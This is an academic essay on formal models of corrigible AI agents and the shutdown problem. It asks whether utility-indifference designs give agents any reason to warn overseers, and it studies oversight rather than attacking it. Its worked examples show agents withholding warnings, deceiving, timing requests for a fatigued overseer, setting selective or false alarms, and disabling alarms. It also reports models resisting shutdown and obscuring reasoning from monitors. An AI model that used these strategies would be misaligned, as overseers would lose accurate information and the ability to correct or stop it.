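# Information-Sharing Incentives in Formal Models of Corrigible Agents

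## The shutdown problem and what counts as a reason to inform

A corrigible agent is an artificial agent that accepts correction, including an order to shut down, from the people responsible for it, who are called the overseer. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI safety research, and a number of formal models have followed. Most of them concern whether the agent obeys a shutdown button and whether it interferes with the button.

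An overseer decides whether to press the shutdown button based on what they know, and a capable agent will often know more about its task than they do. The agent could obey every order it receives and still fail to mention a fact that would have led the overseer to shut it down. So a model can establish whether an agent obeys without establishing whether it has any reason to tell the overseer what they need to know.

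### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The models mostly treat the agent as maximising expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes if it takes that action. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Words like "wants" and "knows" are shorthand here. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, takes them to mean only that the agent acts as if it wanted or knew something.

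An agent of this kind has a default reason to avoid shutdown. The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. The agent resists shutdown because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off, not because it has a separate goal of survival. Writing a shutdown routine into its code does not help if the agent can later modify that code, because it would remove the routine and might conceal the removal.

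Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) don't try to prevent or cause a press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. In his basic setting, the overseer presses the button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. He proves that an agent meeting six fairly innocuous conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

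Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that results like this show that catastrophic resistance is likely. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would go badly, and that an agent with some concern for human preferences would take account of it. He also finds the experimental evidence weak. In the most comprehensive experiment he reviews, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that the next step would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

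Thorstad may well be right about agents that have received a request, but he assumes an overseer who already has grounds to make one. When only the agent knows that something is wrong, it receives no request to comply with.

### Four criteria and five desiderata

Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility twice, first in words and then as requirements on a utility function. The informal description has four parts:

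1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair it, or failing that to notify the programmers.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

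Only the third criterion explicitly requires the agent to inform anyone of anything, and only when a safety measure has broken and the agent does not repair it. The requirement does not apply if the button works perfectly and the problem lies in the task. The phrase "preferably assist" in the first criterion could be stretched to cover a warning about the task, but that reading goes beyond the text.

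The formal model has three steps. The agent takes a first action $a_1$. The overseer then presses the button or does not, and the agent makes an observation $o$ that reveals which. Finally the agent takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers supply a normal utility function $U_N$, a first and possibly flawed attempt at writing down their goals, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine these into a single function $U$ that satisfies five desiderata:

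1. $U$ must give the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. $U$ must not give it an incentive to prevent a press.
3. $U$ must not give it an incentive to press its own button or otherwise cause a press.
4. $U$ must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise $U_N$.

None of the five desiderata mentions notifying anyone, so the second half of the third criterion is missing. Its first half, on repair, has no clear counterpart either. The fifth desideratum could give the agent a reason to share information if $U_N$ happened to assign value to an informed overseer, but the programmers don't trust $U_N$.

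The omission is easy to overlook because the model represents the overseer only through $p(o\,;a_1)$, the probability of each observation given the agent's first action, and has no variable for what the overseer believes. An honest warning and a trick that raise the chance of a press by the same amount are therefore equivalent in the model, unless $U_N$ or $U_S$ happens to distinguish them. Read literally, the third desideratum even counts against some warnings, because an agent that warns the overseer in order to bring about a press has an incentive to cause a press. Soares and colleagues note that not every action that makes a press more likely is manipulative, but the desideratum contains no exception for honest ones. Thorstad drops the corresponding requirement from his own version of the problem, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage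 its own shutdown.

Later restatements have not restored the duty to inform. None of Thornley's three conditions concerns informing, and his summary of the broader notion of corrigibility includes repair but not notification. Thorstad also reduces the third criterion to repair, then excludes the second, third and fourth criteria from his scope. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also divides the problem into three parts, none of which concerns what the overseer knows. The exception is *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), whose model includes the information available to the overseer. It lists withholding information, along with threats and deception, among the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate people to avoid shutdown.

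### Informing, withholding, deceiving, manipulating

Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database and discovers that the transfer will destroy the backups. It informs the overseer if it says so before they decide whether to allow the transfer. It withholds if it files a progress report that says nothing false but leaves out the threat to the backups. It deceives if it reports that the backups are safe. It manipulates if it sends the approval request at the end of the overseer's fourteen-hour shift because by then the overseer approves whatever is on the screen. Carey and Everitt use "manipulation" more broadly, to include deception and withholding. Here it means only influence that doesn't work through what the overseer is told or not told, which keeps the four cases distinct.

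The border between withholding and deceiving is less firm than these cases suggest. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception without reference to statements. One agent deceives another about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the proposition, and the first does not believe it. Here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is reason enough for it to choose its policy.

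The following application to the incomplete progress report is an inference from the definitions. The overseer acts as though the backups were safe and would have acted otherwise had they seen the danger, so they hold a false belief that the agent does not share. Although the overseer reads the same report in both cases, the agent has deceived them if it left the backups out because the overseer would then approve the transfer, but not if it left them out because writing the extra line took effort and it had no stake in the approval.

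Other definitions leave intention out. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Whether silence can be deceptive under this definition depends largely on whether it is a signal, since an overseer who never expected a report learns nothing from its absence. It is simplest to compare models by what the agent does, counting silence as withholding regardless of the agent's reasons, which then need a separate measure.

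### The incentive to inform

The measure is a difference in expected utility:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{report}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{silence}].$$

If Δ is positive, the agent has a reason to inform the overseer, and if it is negative, the agent has a reason to withhold the information. If it is zero, the agent's utility gives it no reason to prefer either. Δ measures the report's value to the agent, which can have the opposite sign from its value to the overseer.

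An agent can have no reason to deceive and still have no reason to inform. It has no reason to deceive if a lie gains it nothing over the honest alternatives, but it has a reason to inform only if a true report gains it something over saying nothing. Suppose an agent's expected utility is the same whatever the overseer believes or does. Neither a lie nor a true report gains it anything, and if composing the report takes even a little time, Δ is slightly negative and the agent stays silent.

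Soares and colleagues draw the same distinction in stating their aim, which is a system that has no incentive to resist correction and, "ideally", also has an incentive to help its programmers find and fix errors. Most of their formal work addresses the first goal. Carey and Everitt also separate the two. Among the measures that might help an overseer know when to press the shutdown button, they list training an agent to detail the consequences of its plans separately from using indifference methods (corrections to the agent's utility that remove its stake in whether the button is pressed) to discourage lying.

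Forbidding deception outright would not solve this problem. Soares and colleagues consider but reject adding penalties for deception to the utility function, because an agent that still gains from the programmers' false beliefs would look for ways to influence the programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition. If the penalty covers only false statements, an agent with a negative Δ can avoid it simply by staying silent.

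### The warning example

An invented example allows a numerical comparison of the models. An agent is about to perform a task. With probability 0.8 the task is safe and worth +5 to the overseer; with probability 0.2 it is harmful and worth −10. Shutdown is worth 0. The overseer knows these probabilities and payoffs but cannot tell a safe task from a harmful one without help.

Without a warning, the overseer expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = +2 from letting the task run. This is better than the 0 they would get from stopping it, so given what they know, they are right to let it run. With a reliable warning, they stop the task only when it is harmful and expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = +4, so the warning is worth 2 to them.

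The overseer may also press the button for some unrelated reason, with a negligible probability that is the same whether the task is safe or harmful. This hardly changes the figures, so the calculations below ignore it. The setup includes it because some of the models use the agent's expected utility *given* a press, which is undefined if a silent agent could never see a press. Carey and Everitt likewise assume, in their result on utility indifference, that each instruction has a positive probability under every policy.

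The agent may decide *in advance* whether to install an alarm that will warn the overseer if the task is harmful, before anyone knows whether it is. Or it may decide *after learning* that the task is harmful whether to report it. The timing matters because several of the models give different results in the two cases.

Now suppose the agent earns 10 for finishing the task, whether or not the task is harmful, and 0 if the overseer stops it. Before it knows whether the task is harmful, it expects 10 without the alarm and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 with it. Once it knows that the task is harmful, it gets 10 by staying silent and 0 by reporting.

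| | Silence | Warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, decision in advance | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Overseer, task known to be harmful | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Agent, decision in advance | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Agent, task known to be harmful | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The agent's incentive to inform is −2 in the first version and −10 in the second, so it stays silent in both. It can do this while still shutting down promptly whenever the button is pressed, and without disabling the button or saying anything untrue. One task in five is harmful, and all of these go ahead, although a warning would have led the overseer to stop them.

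An obvious remedy is to give the agent some utility, *s*, for being stopped. The incentive to inform then becomes 0.2 × (*s* − 10) in advance and *s* − 10 once the agent knows of the harm, so the agent still has a reason to withhold the information if *s* is below 10. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if the utility of shutdown is low enough, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely. In the warning example, the agent loses no utility by staying silent, so even an *s* slightly below 10 is low enough.

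Raising the payoff *s* above 10 makes the incentive positive. At *s* = 12, the agent gains 2 by reporting a harmful task. But it also gains 2 by reporting a safe task as harmful, provided the overseer believes it. The agent would therefore give a warning whatever it found, and an overseer who understood its payoffs would learn nothing from the warning. Soares and colleagues describe a worse possibility, that an agent with a large payoff for shutdown might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press the button. If *s* is exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from a warning, whether true or false.

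## Utility indifference: why a report earns the agent nothing

Suppose an agent earns exactly 10 whether it finishes the task or the overseer stops it. This is a simple case of utility indifference, because the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the overseer presses the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a general correction that makes an agent indifferent in this way. In his motivating scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to do this, so the explosives would still work.

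The correction applies to a chance event that decides whether the explosives go off, such as a quantum measurement. Among worlds that share the same history up to that event, let $U(E_1)$ be the AI's expected utility where the explosives go off, and $U(E_0)$ its expected utility where they don't. In every world with an explosion, the programmers subtract $U(E_1)$ from the AI's utility and add $U(E_0)$. The AI's expected utility is then the same whether or not the explosives go off, and the programmers don't need to understand its goals to make the correction.

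An alternative is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, advises against this because giving a potential superintelligence a false belief could have unpredictable effects. An indifferent agent can know that a press is likely and still have nothing to gain or lose from one.

### Why a fixed payoff fails

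Soares and colleagues begin with a cruder design, which gives the agent $U_N$ if the overseer doesn't press the button and $U_S$ if they do. Shutting down after a press earns a fixed amount $c_{high}$. Write $v_N(a)$ for the utility of a first action $a$ when no press follows. Compare a default action $a^*$ with an action $a^-$ that costs $\chi$ in $v_N$ but lowers the probability of a press by $\delta$. Rearranging their proof gives

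$$\mathbb{E}[U; a^-] - \mathbb{E}[U; a^*] = \delta\,\big(v_N(a^-) - c_{high}\big) - p(\text{no press}; a^*)\,\chi.$$

The agent gains $v_N(a^-) - c_{high}$ each time it avoids a press, and it loses $\chi$ by making the attempt. If $c_{high}$ is low enough, the gain exceeds the loss and the agent takes $a^-$ (Theorem 1). For an action $a^+$ that *raises* the probability of a press by $\delta$, the gain is instead $\delta\,(c_{high} - v_N(a^+))$, so a high enough $c_{high}$ makes the agent seek a press (Theorem 2).

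An honest warning has the form of $a^+$, although Soares and colleagues don't apply the theorem to warnings. In the warning example, a payoff above 10 rewarded false warnings as well as true ones. If giving a warning also lowers $U_N$ by 0.01, no payoff makes honest warning the agent's best option. Honest warning beats silence only if $c_{high}$ is above 10.04, but at those values warning every time is worth more to the agent, provided the overseer believes it.

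Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, used a simulation to test how finely the payoff has to be balanced. His agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. Without lobbying, they gradually discover the drawbacks of petrol cars and press the button after six time steps. The agent can build nine cars per step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied what the agent earned for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby.

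The simulation has no separate action for telling people the truth. If the agent already knew the drawbacks and used capacity to explain them, this would count as lobbying for an earlier button press. The balanced agent builds its ten cars and leaves people to discover the drawbacks themselves.

The right payoff also changes while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects more utility from normal operation than from shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The correction therefore has to change with the agent's own expectations.

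### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's method to their three-step model by adding a term $f(a_1)$ to the shutdown utility:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press} \\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press} \end{cases}$$

They choose $f$ so that, for every first action, both cases have the same expected utility:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O \in \text{Press}; a_1].$$

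The positive term in $f(a_1)$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The negative term subtracts the utility it expects under $U_S$, so it has no reason to cause one. By the time the agent chooses its second action, $f(a_1)$ is a constant and doesn't affect which action is best. After a press, the agent therefore maximises $U_S$ and shuts down (Theorem 3).

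To see how it chooses its first action, let $q$ be the probability of a press given $a_1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] &= (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1] + q\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O \in \text{Press}; a_1] + f(a_1)\big)\\ &= (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1] + q\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1]\\ &= \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press}; a_1].\end{aligned}$$

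The probability $q$ no longer appears. The agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher expected $U_N$ given no press (Theorem 4). It therefore behaves like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, and if it then observes no press, it continues as an ordinary $U_N$-maximiser (Theorem 5).

A warning about the task is useful to the overseer because it changes when they press the button. The agent's expected utility no longer depends on how likely a press is, so a warning that only makes a press more likely doesn't increase that utility. A press can still affect expected utility if it tends to coincide with low values of $U_N$, but that can't happen when $U_N$ is 10 for every finished task.

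### What a report earns

The figures for the warning example follow directly from Theorem 4, although Soares and colleagues don't apply it to reports. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it stays silent and 9.99 if it installs the alarm, because installing it lowers its utility by 0.01. If $U_S$ is 0 after a shutdown, then $f$ is 9.99 when the agent has installed the alarm, so the agent gets 9.99 whether it finishes a safe task or the overseer stops a harmful one. Its incentive to inform is therefore −0.01, and it stays silent even though the warning is worth 2 to the overseer.

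The correction compensates the agent for the utility it loses when the overseer stops it. It doesn't compensate for the utility the agent loses by sending the report, because the correction equals the utility the agent would have received if it had sent the report and nobody had pressed the button.

The result is the same if the agent already knows that the task is harmful. It expects 10 from silence and 9.99 from a report, provided there is some small chance that the overseer reads the report and doesn't press the button. Without that chance, the formula would condition on an event of probability zero. Armstrong (2010) mentions a similar problem, in which the correction would require dividing zero by zero, as one reason to use a quantum event. Before the correction, the agent's incentives to report in the two versions were −2 and −10, even if sending the report itself lost it no utility.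 The correction removes almost all of the agent's reason to withhold the information but gives it no reason to share.

If the report uses no resources, both options are worth exactly 10 and the model doesn't determine which one the agent takes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises this as a general problem with exact indifference. He considers having the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But the agent would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever shutdown was available, so it would have to defer every time, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. A narrower rule, "if indifferent, report", would avoid this difficulty but would apply only to reports that use no resources, and even a short message takes some time and computation.

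*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a small bonus to break a related tie. The agent can refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. Its reward for each action is based on how well that action would serve its original goal if the agent refused, plus a bonus for accepting. The agent therefore accepts, but the bonus is the same whether or not it has reported anything. In the warning example, silence is worth 10 plus the bonus, and a report is worth 9.99 plus the bonus. Any incentive to keep the human informed has to come from the original goal.

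### Faults in the shutdown mechanism

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop safely when the overseer presses the button, but this would take a little extra work. Theorem 6 shows that the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better in $U_N$, however much worse it is in $U_S$. The agent therefore skips the extra work.

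If the machinery can't stop, the agent expects less from $U_S$ after a press, but the correction cancels this loss because the penalty in $f$ shrinks by the same amount. The bonus also grows by whatever the agent saved in $U_N$. Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which leads the agent to behave as if $U_N$ were its entire utility function.

The same reasoning covers repairs and fault reports, although Soares and colleagues apply it only to preserving shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent notices that a crane's brake no longer responds to the button. Repairing the brake or telling the overseer would lower $U_N$ by 0.01, while leaving it broken would lower $U_S$ by 1,000 after a press. The agent compares 9.99 for acting with 10 for not acting, so it does nothing. A fault in the button that stops some presses from registering only lowers $q$, which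 the agent ignores. The agent therefore has no reason to meet the informal criterion on repair and notification if doing so lowers $U_N$ at all.

Armstrong's 2015 paper acknowledges a similar limitation. An indifferent AI has no motivation to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, so he concludes that indifference must be combined with more active measures. In one of Carey's games, a faulty agent lets the human shut it down because avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, while in another it escapes shutdown because avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off. Writing a report takes work, so for reports this small difference will usually favour silence.

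Some forms of indifference may avoid this flaw. Soares and colleagues state that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure in Theorem 6, while Armstrong writes only that a small tweak may resolve it. Holtman claims to have solved the problem with a safety layer that satisfies all five desiderata and gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. Such an agent might well have a reason to report damage to the layer, but satisfying the desiderata doesn't give it a reason to warn the overseer about the task.

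### When the agent has a reason to be open

Theorem 4 also implies that the agent won't give up any utility to hide a fault from an overseer whose only response would be to press the button. Suppose the alarm is already installed and disabling it would reduce the agent's utility by 1. Without the correction, the agent disables the alarm because it expects a utility of 9 from doing so and 8 from leaving it on. The correction raises the expected utility of leaving it on to 10, so the agent leaves it on. An uncorrected agent that knew the task was harmful would give up as much as 10 to keep the overseer from finding out.

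The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the default. If logs go to the overseer automatically and tampering with them takes effort, an indifferent agent leaves them alone. If the overseer learns only what the agent writes down, and writing takes effort, the agent writes nothing. Hudson similarly advises developers using his design to make sure that blocking an update always involves some loss to the agent, because the transformation doesn't discourage blocking that involves none.

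Hudson also reports experiments in which a prompt based on his transformation drastically reduced how often language models obscured their written reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This supports the idea that removing an agent's stake in shutdown reduces concealment. It is weaker evidence that doing so leads agents to volunteer information, since the models only had to refrain from obscuring reasoning that the monitor could already read.

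The correction removes the incentive to hide information only for the event it addresses. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a 2010 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that an AI indifferent to the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways of shutting it down. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least neutralise the other countermeasures first, which could give people time. In the warning example, if the overseer responds to the alarm by cutting the power instead of pressing the button, the agent gets no compensation. Even if sounding the alarm uses up no utility, it is worth only 8 to the agent, against 10 for silence, so the agent again has a reason to withhold the warning.

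The agent benefits from reporting when the overseer's help would sufficiently increase the agent's own utility from the task. Suppose reporting reduces the agent's utility by 0.01, and the overseer responds to a report by either pressing the button or providing help that raises $U_N$ from 10 to 11. The agent expects 10.99 from reporting and 10 from silence, so it reports, even if the report makes a press 99% likely. An uncorrected agent that received zero utility after a shutdown would report only if the probability of a press were below about 9%.

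This could bring serious problems to light, but what the overseer learns depends on what the agent needs for the task. The agent whose database transfer will destroy the company's backups might need a second server. If it can get one only by showing the overseer its full plan, it will do so, revealing the threat to the backups. If a one-line request is enough, it will send that instead.

### Other forms of indifference

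*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three goals for these methods. *Effective disbelief* makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. A *seamless transition* switches the agent from one reward to another without the agent planning around the switch. *Event-dependent rewards* let the agent's reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to influence that event. The paper's example of the last goal is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert. The robot later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear wristbands, so without a correction it gives one to everyone.

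Most of their methods give the same result for warnings as utility indifference. The applications to the warning example are inferences from the methods' definitions. With effective disbelief, the agent can plan as if the shutdown signal will never get through, so it compares 10 without a report to 9.99 with one. In a seamless transition, it maximises its original reward until the switch and makes the same comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that it would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it would also have no reason to report that the correction was missing. The separate note *Indifference utility functions* bases the compensation on cases where someone presses the button but the change of utility fails to go through. In the warning example, those cases are also worth 10 without a report and 9.99 with one.

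For event-dependent rewards, the *causal counterfactual* replaces the press with substitute events that the agent can't influence. A press counts towards the reward only to the extent that it would have happened whatever the agent did. This excludes any press that depends on a warning, so the agent still earns nothing by giving one.

Their *policy counterfactual* can give a different result. It bases the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. The concert robot's reward, for example, would depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. Suppose the default policy is to tell the overseer everything about the task before starting, and the agent receives 10 for shutting down if the overseer would then have pressed the button, or 10 for finishing if they would not. An agent that knows the task is harmful, and knows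 that a fully informed overseer would stop it, earns 10 by shutting itself down and 9.99 by reporting first. It still has no reason to report, but it doesn't carry out the harmful task.

If the agent can't predict what the overseer would decide, it does have a reason to report. Suppose it thinks either decision is equally likely. It expects 5 if it acts on its own guess and 9.99 if it reports and waits for the answer, so its incentive to inform is +4.99.

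However, the reward now depends on a hypothetical press instead of the real one. If the agent departs from the default policy and the overseer presses the button in alarm, the agent has no reason to obey, because the overseer wouldn't have pressed it under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves warn that the method isn't useful when people want actual control over the agent.

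## When utility indifference rewards withholding or selective warning

An agent with the utility indifference correction chooses its first action to maximize the $U_N$ it expects if nobody presses the button. When every finished task is worth 10, the agent is indifferent to which tasks the overseer stops. If some finished tasks are worth more to the agent than others, it can have a reason to warn the overseer or to keep them uninformed, because a warning changes the mix of tasks that go ahead.

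### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a coin toss. The agent gets a $U_N$ of 10 if the coin comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a mechanical arm that will press its shutdown button on tails. If it watches, its expected $U_N$ given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected $U_N$ given no press is 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

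The arm has no effect on the coin, and the agent doesn't need to believe otherwise. The agent gains because the arm raises its expected $U_N$ given no press to 10, and the compensation for a press rises to 10 as well. When the coin comes up tails and the arm presses the button, the agent still gets an expected 10. This works however unlikely the good outcome is, so Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might take wild gambles and arrange for a press whenever they fail. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that its programmers press the button for it. If an existing arm instead presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. The correction therefore doesn't rule out incentives to cause or prevent a press.

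Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcomes an agent should expect after learning that it took that action. David Lewis criticised that theory for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, if a gene caused both heart disease and a habit of rising early, someone who followed the theory might stay in bed because getting up would be bad news about their genes, even though rising early is itself harmless. The indifferent agent conditions on nobody pressing the button instead of on its own action, but the arm has a similar effect to staying in bed. It makes the good outcome more likely *given* that nobody presses the button, but no more likely overall.

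Other designs have the same flaw. Arbital describes one that gives fixed weights to the two utility functions, such as 0.75 to $U_N$ given no press and 0.25 to $U_S$ given a press, whatever the real probability of a press. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits. The button then stays unpressed only if the asteroid misses, so the plan scores well given no press, even though the Earth is in as much danger as before. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of such proposals, explains that the agent can manipulate these conditional probabilities because its calculation ignores how unlikely it now is that the button stays unpressed.

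Setting the weight equal to the real probability of a press doesn't obviously help. Arbital considers a simple rule of this kind and expects it to have no stable answer. If the chance of a press is 10%, the agent benefits from committing to a press on impact. That commitment raises the chance to 99%, which makes the opposite commitment look better, and so on.

### Replacing the arm with an alarm

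An alarm can do the same job as the arm, with the overseer pressing the button. Soares and colleagues don't extend their case to warnings, so the results below are inferences from Theorem 4. Let $u_s$ be the agent's $U_N$ for finishing a safe task and $u_h$ its $U_N$ for finishing a harmful one. Without an alarm, both kinds of task go ahead, and the agent expects $0.8u_s + 0.2u_h$. With an alarm, the overseer stops every harmful task, so only safe ones remain among the cases without a press, and the agent expects $u_s$. Its incentive to inform is therefore

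$$\Delta = u_s - (0.8u_s + 0.2u_h) = 0.2\,(u_s - u_h).$$

Three agents transferring a company's records illustrate the possibilities. The *neutral* agent gets 10 utility for any finished transfer. The *careful* agent places some value on the backups, so it gets only 4 for a transfer that destroys them. The *hasty* agent gets more utility for a faster transfer, and it gets 20 for one that destroys the backups because that transfer is so fast.

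| Agent | $U_N$ if safe | $U_N$ if harmful | Silence | Alarm | Incentive to inform | Incentive without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Careful | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 10 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Hasty | 10 | 20 | 12 | 10 | −2 | −4 |

The last column assumes that shutdown is worth 0 to an uncorrected agent. The correction raises the incentive by 2 in every row because it gives the agent 10 units of utility whenever the overseer stops a harmful task, which happens one time in five. This is enough to make the careful agent warn the overseer, but the hasty agent still withholds the information. If the alarm is already in place, the hasty agent would give up as much as 2 units of utility to disable it, while the neutral agent would give up nothing.

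The hasty agent is the most worrying of the three because it represents the kind of error the button is meant to correct. Holtman points out that a loophole in a utility function may lead an agent to maximise its utility through unforeseen and highly undesirable actions. Such actions score well on $U_N$, so the correction leaves the agent a reason to stay silent. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers would shut it down if they saw something that $U_N$ counts as very good news. The agent would have a reason to modify the programmers so that they no longer reacted that way. Hiding the news from them would also prevent the shutdown, with less effort.

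The hasty agent would do better still with an alarm that sounds when the task is *safe*. If the overseer trusts it, only harmful tasks go ahead, and the agent expects 20 instead of 12. The overseer then expects 0.2 × (−10) = −2, which is worse than with no alarm. This works only on a trusting overseer, since one who knew how the agent had set the alarm would press the button whenever it stayed quiet.

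### False alarms

The careful agent seems to behave well, but it installs the alarm for a reason that has nothing to do with harm to the overseer. Let $m$ be its expected $U_N$ across the cases where nobody presses the button, and let $P$ be the total probability of those cases. If the agent gets the overseer to stop one more kind of case, with probability $r$ and value $u$, its expected utility changes by

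$$\frac{r\,(m-u)}{P-r}.$$

This is positive whenever $u$ is below $m$, so the agent gains from a press in any case that is worse than average by its own measure, whatever the overseer thinks of that case. Each such press also raises the average, so cases that used to be acceptable may now fall below it.

Suppose safe transfers are sometimes slow. With probability 0.5 the transfer is safe and fast, which is worth 13 to the careful agent. With probability 0.3 it is safe and slow, which is worth 5. The average for a safe transfer is still 10, and the overseer values both kinds at +5. An honest alarm is worth 10 to the agent, as before. An alarm that also sounds for slow transfers is worth 13, because only the fast ones go ahead. The agent therefore has a reason to report falsely that slow transfers will destroy the backups.

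An overseer who believes these alarms stops half of all transfers and expects 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, compared with 4 from an honest alarm. Learning how the agent has set the alarm wouldn't solve the problem, because an alarm would still mean a 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% chance of harm. Letting the task run after an alarm is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1, so the overseer is right to press the button even though most of the alarms are false.

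Some distortion remains even if $U_N$ matches the overseer's own values exactly, at +5 for a safe task and −10 for a harmful one. The agent then expects a utility of 2 from silence and 5 from an alarm, so it values the alarm at 3, although the alarm is worth only 2 to the overseer. It would install the alarm even if doing so reduced utility by 2.5, leaving the overseer with 1.5 instead of 2. This happens because the correction credits the agent with 5 whenever the overseer stops a harmful task, although stopping it is worth 0 to the overseer.

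### When the agent already knows

These incentives apply to an agent that doesn't yet know whether the task is harmful. An agent that already knows the task is harmful expects $u_h$ given no press, whether it reports the harm or stays silent. The careful and hasty agents then have the same incentive to inform as the neutral one, which is zero, or −0.01 if writing the report lowers $U_N$ by 0.01.

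The careful agent would therefore install an alarm before checking the backups, but if it checked first and found the problem, it would say nothing. It needs a device that works without its later cooperation, as the arm does, because once it found the problem it would have no reason to keep an earlier resolution to speak up. The change improves the hasty agent's incentives, since it no longer gains anything by hiding a harm it is certain of.

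The careful agent's interest in the alarm doesn't decline steadily as it learns more. Suppose the overseer misses 1% of alarms, and let $q$ be the probability the agent gives to harm. With the alarm, its expected $U_N$ given no press is

$$\frac{10(1-q) + 4(0.01q)}{(1-q) + 0.01q},$$

and with silence it is $10(1-q) + 4q$. The difference is the incentive to install the alarm:

| Probability of harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
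|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to inform | +1.19 | +2.94 | +4.90 | +2.96 | +0.54 | 0 |

The incentive grows as the agent more strongly suspects harm, then falls sharply when the agent is almost certain of it. At that point, the cases where the overseer does not press the button are mostly ones where the alarm sounded and the overseer missed it, so they are worth little more to the agent than staying silent.

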